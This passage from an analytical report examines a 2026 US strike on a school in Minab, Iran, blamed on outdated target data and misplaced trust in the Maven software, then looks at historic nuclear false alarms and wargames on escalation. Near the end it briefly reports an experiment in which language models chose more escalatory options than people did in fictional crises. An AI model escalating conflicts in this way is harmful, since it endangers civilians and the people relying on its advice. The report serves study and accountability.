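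Albergotti's sources, mostly former officials, explained how the military normally checks a fixed site such as this one. Central Command keeps a list of potential targets built up over decades, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The weakness of this process is that reviewers request the comparison only after noticing something odd, although it is most useful for finding changes they have missed.

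American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting.

Senior officers also seem to have been warned directly. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) describes a CNN report in which three sources said messages had told senior officials that the target intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went on the strike list anyway. According to Egypt Independent, two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings concerned the target data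 in general, and the published excerpts do not show that any named the school.

Many people handle a target list, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If five reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of spotting a stale label, all five would miss it only about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But if all five relied on the same database entry, they could all miss it for the same reason, and the failure rate could stay near 30%. A lawyer who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" will correctly conclude that the law permits an attack on such a facility, but that conclusion does not reveal the school. Similarly, the agreement between the two Patriot batteries near Karbala was weak evidence if the same fault had misled both.

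### The review that did not take place

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have started from different information. The Biden administration built up offices for this work after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021 because of a misidentification. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) puts the new staff at about 166 people and cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

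Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these civilian-harm offices. He cut several teams by roughly 90%, from well over 100 people to fewer than 20, and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning and operations. The military did not require their review, although it had become routine in recent years.

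A reviewer of this kind maps the civilians around a target, estimates how many will be present and looks for less dangerous ways to attack. This work starts with finding the local schools and clinics, rather than with a list of enemy installations. Officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised doubts about the site, but it seems to have had a good chance of doing so, because the school had a website and a painted playground.

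Assuming a basic check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, and harder cases would take longer. Working 40 hours a week, ten people could do this in a little over a week, while the one person left after the cuts would need more than 12 weeks. The Pentagon therefore had enough people to check the targets before the cuts, but afterwards it would have had to borrow staff, postpone part of the attack or accept unchecked targets.

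### The missiles and the count of the dead

At 10:15 that morning, after the war had begun, Iranian state media announced that schools across the country would close, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff called parents to collect their children. Many families later said they had half an hour or less between the call and the explosion. One man picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their father. The man heard the explosions ten minutes later.

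Airwars (2026) collected accounts that the first missile hit between 11:16 and 11:20. A teacher in the yard with her preschool class said the second hit less than a minute later. Other reports put the strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters for judging responsibility because nobody could have corrected the label in a minute, but in 40 minutes someone might have seen reports of a burning school and stopped a second launch.

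The missiles probably hit their intended coordinates. According to a New York Times analysis summarised by Polskie Radio, American missiles hit at least six buildings on the base next to the school, two of them in the middle of the roof. A stray missile would not explain this pattern. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the preliminary inquiry's finding that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A test of whether the missiles hit their coordinates would therefore have counted the attack on the school as a success.

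Iranian officials have issued several death tolls. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story from March, gives one figure in its summary and a lower one from state media in its text. The prosecutor of Minab county reduced the official count in April, but Iran's mission to the United Nations was still using the older figure in November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.

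| Dead | Who gave the figure | When | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 students | Iran's education ministry | 1 March | Airwars |
| At least 168 | Iranian state media | March | KSL |
| At least 175 | Iranian authorities | March | Human Rights Watch |
| 182 | CNN summary | March | KSL |
| 156, including 120 students | Prosecutor of Minab county | April | Airwars |
| At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars' own count | October | Airwars |
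| 168 | Iran's UN mission | November | Tehran Times |

The figures of 156 and 157 are the most reliable because they rest on lists of names. The prosecutor counted 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars matched names with independent sources and reconstructed family trees to group siblings and parents. It found 123 children aged 13 or under, three more than the prosecutor's count of students. The two may have used different definitions, since some children at the school may not have been registered pupils.

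The condition of the bodies may explain why early figures were too high. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of them, and officials later needed DNA tests for many. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said that only regime sources had confirmed the toll. The objection was fair at the time, but Airwars has since answered most of it. Iran still uses the figure of 168, which gives doubters an unnecessary argument, because its own prosecutor's lower figure is better supported and hardly less terrible.

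### AI's share of the blame

Within days of the strike, many people suspected that AI was involved. The Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarrelled in public over the military use of Claude, and news reports had linked the model to the American capture of Venezuela's president. The attack had also hit 1,000 targets in a day, which looked like the work of AI.

Albergotti's article in March argued against this. His sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists years before a war. On this view, the decisive mistake was that analysts overlooked the school or failed to record it where planners would see it. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can compare many images and search public records faster than any staff.

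The first half of that argument is strong, because the label was wrong before the Pentagon used any version of Maven, and the 2019 remarks show that the failure to pass on a correction was several years old. The second half is more doubtful. Software that compared the images might have found the school, but Central Command's actual software took in the site and let it through. Albergotti wrote six months before officials from the inquiry spoke about their findings, so he could not consider their evidence.

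Those officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence or contradictions in a target's file. It isn't clear where they got this idea. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company had no duty to vouch for the data in the system or to find faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people who knew its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They also said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

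Maven could have worked exactly as the contract required while its users relied on a check that nobody had built. The staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. This differs a little from the usual example of automation bias, in which people accept a wrong answer from a computer.

Suppose 5% of the entries on a list are stale. If the software catches 80% of stale entries and never flags a good one, an entry without a flag has only about a 1% chance of being stale: 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95). If the software has no such check, the chance remains 5%, but a planner who believes it does will still think the chance is about 1%. The officers on the Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they treated silence from a broken IFF system as evidence.

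CNN's report complicates the officials' account. If senior commanders read that the target data was years out of date and approved the strikes anyway, the software did not mislead them on that point. Junior staff may have trusted Maven while their superiors knew about the warnings and knowingly accepted the risk. Alternatively, the warnings may have been stored in a database and never shown on Maven's screens, so that the software's design helped to conceal the risk. The full inquiry could settle this by showing which warnings applied to the Minab entry, who opened them, and what Maven displayed beside the target.

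Crootof, a law professor, thinks that the argument over AI distracts from the Pentagon's own choices. The department designed the process for selecting targets and abolished the offices that might have improved it. She accepts that AI can spread old errors faster and make people too confident, but she considers these known risks that an institution can choose to manage. In her comparison with the Vincennes, she writes that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner, but the Navy's inquiry found that a sailor had typed "F-14" on the display. The Navy's finding supports her argument better, because in both cases people supplied the wrong label and their colleagues then trusted the screen.

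Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, also holds people responsible. He told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, he said, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The decline he describes began before Hegseth's cuts, which suggests that restoring the civilian-harm teams would repair only part of the system.

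All these witnesses have interests to protect. Officials in the inquiry may prefer to blame an order from above and a contractor's product, and Palantir wants to keep its largest military customer. Former officials may be defending the programme they built, although Shanahan's remarks are unflattering to his old profession. The physical evidence does not depend on their accounts. Satellite photographs show that the school was separated from the base years before the strike, and officials from the inquiry agree that the American classification did not change.

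The evidence shows that an outdated label caused the school to be misidentified as hostile, and that neither Maven nor the people using it corrected the label. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven's vision algorithms examined the school and mistook it for a barracks, so the published figures on how well they recognise tanks are not directly relevant here. A flawless detector would have correctly reported a two-storey building.

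The strike might still have happened without Maven, since the label would have been just as wrong and the naval base just as attractive a target. But a staff working more slowly might have prepared a shorter target list or spent longer on each entry. AI most plausibly contributed by making a very large first-day attack practical with little human checking, and by giving some of the staff a reason to think that checking had already happened. How much it contributed remains unknown.

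### The check that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the function told reporters that it looks for facts that would disqualify the target and for contradictions that human reviewers may have missed, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Palantir has not published how many anomalies it has caught or missed, or how often it has raised false alarms.

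The function is very close to what some Central Command staff thought they had before the war. Its later addition shows that Palantir could build such a check within months, which weakens any claim that the technology could not detect stale labels. It doesn't prove that Palantir owed the staff this check earlier.

The value of an AI tool that checks target entries depends mostly on the records it can read. If it searches only the main database, it may find that an entry is old, but it cannot find remarks that an analyst left in a separate tool. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That could have worked at Minab because the school was easy to find online. It would work less well where maps are poor, and an enemy could exploit it by registering a headquarters as a kindergarten.

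Suppose the function examines 1,000 targets, ten of which are stale. If it catches 80% of the stale ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will produce about 58 warnings, eight of them correct. Staff would have 58 files to study instead of 1,000. Most of the warnings would be false, but a false alarm here takes an analyst an hour or so to check and does not lead anyone to fire. The function would still miss two stale targets. If commanders treated the 942 unflagged entries as certified and stopped checking them, they would repeat the mistake that some of their staff had already made with Maven.

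Human approval may not help much if it comes at the end of a fast process. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress this on 16 September. An officer who can approve or reject a target, but has no time to open its file, can exercise control only by rejecting targets that look fine on the screen.

### Nine months without an admission

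Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, but President Trump suggested in early March that Iran had done it. When reporters asked him on 11 March about the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, he said, "I don't know about that." Two days later Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. In July Trump told Fox News that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

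Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an admission. In May he told the House of Representatives that the damage was connected with an American attack, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). But as of late November, the U.S. government had still not formally acknowledged responsibility. By comparison, it admitted shooting down Flight 655 on the day it happened, and Iran admitted shooting down Flight 752 after three days.

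The investigation moved faster than its publication. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, based on a CNN report, says that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the further delay was needed to trace mistakes that went back years. Officials who spoke in September called the work nearly complete.

A separate intelligence review had not begun by early July, and nobody had ordered one. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the usual first step, assessing whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally then examine all the available evidence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider campaign. For a strike of this importance, they would almost always start at once.

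CNN's sources gave different reasons. One said that the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid repeating June 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the programme. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job after that episode. Both explanations could be true, since a procedural obstacle could suit officials who did not want the review's findings.

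The secrecy had a military drawback. Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders, who could have used a list of what had gone wrong, were still choosing targets in Iran. The Minab label came from a database that had supplied many others, and a government's refusal to discuss one outdated entry makes it harder to warn its own forces about the rest.

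### Consequences in law, in Congress and for the war

The laws of war do not excuse an attack merely because the attacker believed a label that marked the target as military. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Amnesty International concluded in March that the United States had broken these rules.

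In September a UN fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion, finding that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes its finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission made the same finding about a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, another Iranian town, on the same day. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding concerns what the Americans could have checked and does not mean that they set out to kill children. The reported warnings about old data therefore matter legally as well as militarily.

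In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in the Iran strikes and whether it would investigate the school attack as a war crime. Senators demanded the inquiry's release again in July. On 9 November, Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which cited the school attack and the changes to civilian protection. This pressure had led to hearings and Cooper's testimony by late November, but the inquiry's report had still not been released.

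Iran has taken the case to court, and families claimed compensation from the United States at a first hearing in Tehran in November. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reports an Iranian official's statement that Iran had also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, and was considering the International Criminal Court. Sputnik is Russian state media and took the statement from an Iranian state broadcaster, so the article is better evidence of what Iran says it is doing than of how far the cases have advanced.

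The school has also become a political memorial. Visitors walk over American and Israeli flags painted at the entrance and pass photographs of the dead children, some with a note about what the child had wanted to become. One boy's father told a reporter there that he wanted to know how a country with the best satellites could have attacked a school. The reputation of American technology makes it harder to believe that the strike was a mistake, as it did after the loss of Flight 655.

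There is no public evidence that the strike changed the course of the war or the terms either government would accept. The war had begun earlier that morning, so Iran already had reason to fight back, and its response cannot be attributed to the school strike. The same error during a tense peace, or in a limited strike meant as a warning, could have had a much larger effect, because Iran would have had to decide whether the attack was the start of a war.

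The strike may still have influenced negotiations. Public anger may have made it harder for Iranian leaders to offer concessions, or the deaths may have given them another argument for ending the fighting. As with the 1988 ceasefire, the leaders' public statements do not reliably show which of these happened.

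## The Soviet false missile warning of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a Soviet military bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Within minutes it had reported five missiles. There were none, and the officer on duty told his superiors that the warning was false. He had only minutes to find the error, unlike the staff who handled the Minab target.

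The computer applied rules that engineers wrote, so the case is evidence about older automation rather than machine learning. But the computer did much the same job as a modern classifier, with "missile launch" as one of its categories.

### How the satellites detected a launch

The warning came from a satellite system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that development began in the early 1970s and that the military formally accepted the system in December 1982. By September 1983 seven satellites were working. Each followed a long elliptical orbit that kept it high above the northern hemisphere most of the time.

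The hot exhaust of a rising missile appears as a bright moving spot on an infrared sensor. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that the exhaust would stand out against black space. A computer analysed the signal automatically, and operators could also watch the sensors' images.

The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the software classified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. It was afternoon at the American bases. Podvig reports that a Soviet commission blamed the software for misreading the signal in difficult lighting. His source is General Yuri Votintsev, a retired commander of the missile-defence forces, who disclosed the incident in 1993. The commission's report is not public. The explanation is plausible because a system less than a year in service would not yet have operated under every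 combination of sun, cloud and orbit.

### Petrov's reasons

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, draws on a 1999 Washington Post account in which the missiles appeared one after another. After the later ones appeared, the computer raised its warning to "missile attack" and automatically sent it to the headquarters of the early-warning army. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The operators watching the picture saw no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

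Petrov later said that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, which was known to raise false alarms. His distrust was reasonable. Almost two decades later, Podvig (2002) still concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect single launches.

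Popular accounts add that ground radar had not confirmed the attack, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm. A missile from the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, and ground radar cannot detect it until it comes over the horizon. According to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), Petrov told a Russian news agency that he had called his superiors after two minutes. At that point the radars would have detected nothing even if the attack had been real. The lack of radar confirmation therefore proved nothing, as was also true of the lack of a signal from the broken IFF on the Gettysburg.

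PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, is sceptical of Petrov's story. It points out that his interviews differ on whether he was allowed to use the visual operators' reports and on why he left the army. It also quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellites were still undergoing trials and were not connected to the system for ordering retaliation. Lata's claim is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, in which Oko was formally in service and the alarm apparently reached the General Staff. Lata was writing more than 36 years after the alarm, so his memory may be no better than Petrov's.

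Votintsev's disclosure supports the main facts, including the alarm and Petrov's part in it, but the account of Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself. Podvig has found almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents and has had to rely mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### The checks above him

The chain of command makes it very unlikely that Petrov alone stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles, although a report from The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), says he did. His centre handled only the satellites. The early-warning army above it also received radar data, and passed its assessment to the headquarters of the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff.

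If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would have contacted the political leadership. Together they could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for confirmation, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone and rejected it, partly because their radars would detect the missiles too late.

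Podvig concludes that the alarm would probably have been recognised as false even without Petrov, and that the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The preliminary command would still have been a serious step. It would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had several false alarms of its own shortly before, and declassified documents make them easier to reconstruct. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern unmistakably matched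 an attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

The pattern was convincing because it came from software designed to simulate an attack. NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and it had somehow passed into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was woken by a call from his military assistant. By his later account, he was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm the attack.

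Petrov's reasoning from the small number of missiles would not have helped at NORAD. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 100. If half of false alarms but only one in 100 real attacks would show five missiles or fewer, an alarm that small is 5,000 times as likely to be false as real. If nearly every real attack but only one in 100 false alarms would show more than a thousand missiles, an alarm that large is about as likely to be real as false, and an officer needs a separate sensor to decide.

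The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to impress a visiting party official and did not tell his superiors. Podvig writes that this set off a false alarm of a missile attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the reported missiles would have landed.

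The American alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, to show that the circuits worked. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Podvig reconstructs the night of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles.

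| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
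| 02:49 | He upgrades it to a conference for senior commanders |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

The commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing throughout, but they did so 29 minutes after NORAD's first all-clear. SAC and the Pentagon could check reports of submarine-launched missiles against data they received directly from some sensors. For land-based missiles, they had only NORAD's processed figures, which the faulty chip was corrupting. Three days later, the error returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent the crews to their aircraft again.

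The chip may not fully explain the errors. One display showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June, but changing zeros to twos would produce neither number. The chip also did not fail again when tested. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that another malfunction could cause another false alert, but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible.

Two scholars cited by the National Security Archive were less confident. Scott Sagan argued that officers might have gone further if the alarm had come during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Bruce Blair thought that safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when the United States added an option to launch its missiles while under attack. William Odom, the assistant who had woken Brzezinski, had opposed that option. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019),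 he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack.

In other cases, the radar detected a real object but misidentified it. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object falling from space for a submarine-launched missile. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. A better classifier might have helped in Oregon, whereas the Russian operators needed the launch notice.

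### RYaN and the sum of small signs

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, said in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) that the agency's "main objective" was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Officers abroad watched for lights on late in ministries, blood drives and unusual movements by officials. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not find the signs they reported alarming, but reported them because Moscow had asked for them.

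The KGB also used a computer model, which an American intelligence advisory board described in a secret 1990 report. The model weighted about 40,000 military, political and economic items to compare Soviet strength with American strength, which it set at 100. The KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 reasonably safe, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. The people who built the model chose the weights, so the score looked exact but partly reflected their own fears.

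Such a programme can misjudge the chance of an attack even when every observation is accurate. Suppose officers watch for 100 signs, each of which has a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight and a 20% chance before an attack. In an ordinary fortnight they will see about ten. If headquarters starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack and doubles the odds for each sign reported, without lowering them for each sign that is absent, it will end at about 50%.

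The mistake is to leave out the 90 signs that did not appear. An officer ordered to report lit windows has no reason to report dark ones. Each absence slightly lowers the odds of an attack, multiplying them by 0.8/0.9. Together, the 90 absences cut the odds by a factor of about 40,000, and the chance of an attack falls to roughly one in 40,000. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, although a single military exercise could keep several ministries working late and put more officials on the road.

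In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put nuclear-armed fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 report concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". A 1984 CIA estimate had found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the historian Simon Miles has since argued that there was no real war scare.

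*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) finds evidence of both propaganda and real fear. Soviet documents released later suggest that senior people in the military, intelligence and the Politburo feared a first strike to varying degrees. The aircraft alert is good evidence that Soviet commanders took precautions, but weak evidence that anyone was about to order an attack. There is also no public evidence that the September alarm affected what happened in November. Petrov did not share RYaN's premise, but an officer who believed that a surprise attack was likely might have taken the same five reported missiles for the first of many.

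### AI inside early warning

Governments have not disclosed how far they have put AI into missile warning, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the extent of military adoption is still debated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites an American strategy for a joint command network that uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the network. This is evidence of a plan to connect the systems, but it does not show that a trained classifier will judge whether missiles are on their way.

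SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) argues that AI improves strategic warning but adds vulnerabilities and uncertainty. Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that AI in nuclear command would make false alarms more likely, but gives no data. AI could also make them rarer, since a classifier trained on enough cloud reflections might have recognised the one that caused the 1983 alarm. Settling the question would require comparing the false-alarm rates of warning systems with and without AI, which governments keep secret.

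The training data are a good reason for doubt. Engineers can collect thousands of examples of clouds, satellites and test launches, but they would have to simulate a massive nuclear attack because nobody has ever recorded one. A classifier trained on such simulations would probably mistake a simulated attack for a real one if it leaked into the live system, as one did in 1979, because it would look just like the training examples. Nobody could check against real cases whether a 95% score for "massive attack" was well calibrated. This is an inference from how classifiers work, and no public test has examined it.

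Podvig draws a different argument from June 1980, when operators gave weight to random numbers on a display although their sensor data showed no attack. He asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. A telephone call to NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its conclusion. The operators' behaviour in 1980 supports this argument but is not direct evidence of how people would respond to AI.

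Operators do not always defer to a machine. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed. Podvig thinks that the poor reputation of Soviet equipment made people more willing to doubt it. Operators could be less willing to doubt a more reliable system. For example, if AI cut false alarms from ten a year to one, but crews believed 20% of them instead of 1%, they would believe twice as many false alarms a year.

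### Conventional errors that reach nuclear forces

A battlefield program can affect nuclear decisions even if it has no link to nuclear command. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this can happen. It starts from entanglement, which means that conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Russia's Iskander launcher can carry either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. These dual uses are facts, but what SIPRI says would happen after an error is an argument.

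Suppose a classifier correctly identifies an Iskander launcher, and a commander destroys it, thinking it holds conventional missiles. If the warheads were nuclear, the other side has lost part of its deterrent and may conclude that the attacker is hunting for the rest. As with the T-72s in Ukraine, the label left out the most important fact. Here that fact was the type of warhead, which no camera could have shown.

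Decision-support systems could add to the danger when leaders use them to judge what an opponent intends. SIPRI expects AI to be good at predictions that depend on physics, such as where a missile will land, but bad at inferring intentions from actions. As evidence, it cites an experiment in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did in fictional crises.

SIPRI also argues that AI could help a state find mobile launchers and submarines, which might lead an opponent to fire its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. It thinks large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

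The time available for correcting an error depends on how a country plans to launch. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States can launch on warning within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Podvig is less sure about Russia. Since 2020, its doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable warning data, but he suspects that the procedures still resemble the Soviet ones. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but a person who believes a false report can still give the wrong order.

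Conventional attacks have reached nuclear forces in recent wars. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons. When India and Pakistan fought in 2025, strikes hit nuclear-related military infrastructure while outsiders spread false information. Matt Korda of SIPRI, quoted in defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates*, said this combination risked a nuclear crisis. AI is not known to have misidentified anything in either case, and no public record shows such an error leading a state to raise its nuclear alert.

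## Wargames and experiments on escalation after an error

Researchers study invented crises because governments seldom explain fully why they retaliated or held back, and nobody can rerun a real crisis without the error that set it off. In a wargame, people play commanders or political leaders, and each choice changes the situation they face next. In a survey experiment, people read a short account of an incident and say how they would respond. The researchers vary one detail, such as whether a person or a program fired the shot, and randomly assign who reads which version. If the groups answer differently, that detail is the likely reason.

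Few of these studies include a misidentified object. Most begin after a weapon has been fired in error and examine how the other side responds.

### RAND's game of fast machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which players used AI and autonomous systems in a conflict. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. This could happen if two systems fired on each other within seconds, before either player had decided whether to fight.

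Players also signal resolve by changing how much autonomy they give their systems. This is risky when identification is uncertain, because a commander who lets launchers fire more freely also removes the person who might have recognised a friendly aircraft. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A captain who turns his ship away and switches off its fire-control radar may be showing that he doesn't want to fight, but a classifier trained on ship types would still give the ship the same label.

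RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. A single game can show that fast systems may cause escalation, but not how much they add to the risk, because there is no game with slower systems to compare it with.

### A lost drone and a lost crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran crises in two versions, in which national security professionals played a side that lost either a drone or an aircraft with people aboard. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, no team proposed retaliatory strikes for the drone, while every team chose to retaliate for the crewed aircraft. He checked the result with a survey experiment.

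In a similar real case on 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) argues that a wider war did not follow because the aircraft had no crew. President Trump said at the time that he had called off a strike because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. That may not have been his only reason, but it matches what the officers did in the games.

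If the result also holds for errors, the victim's government may care more about how many people were killed than about what kind of mistake killed them. The games did not test this, because they varied what was lost but did not compare deliberate shots with mistaken ones. Officers may also be influenced by knowing that nobody will die if they recommend retaliation in a game.

The overall risk of escalation can rise even when each incident provokes less retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make clashes more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. If drones tripled the number of clashes, each would have to be less than a third as likely to escalate for the total risk to fall.

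### Judging an accident by a machine

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (*Algorithms and Influence*, 2022) come closest to testing whether people forgive a machine's mistake. They asked US national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved.

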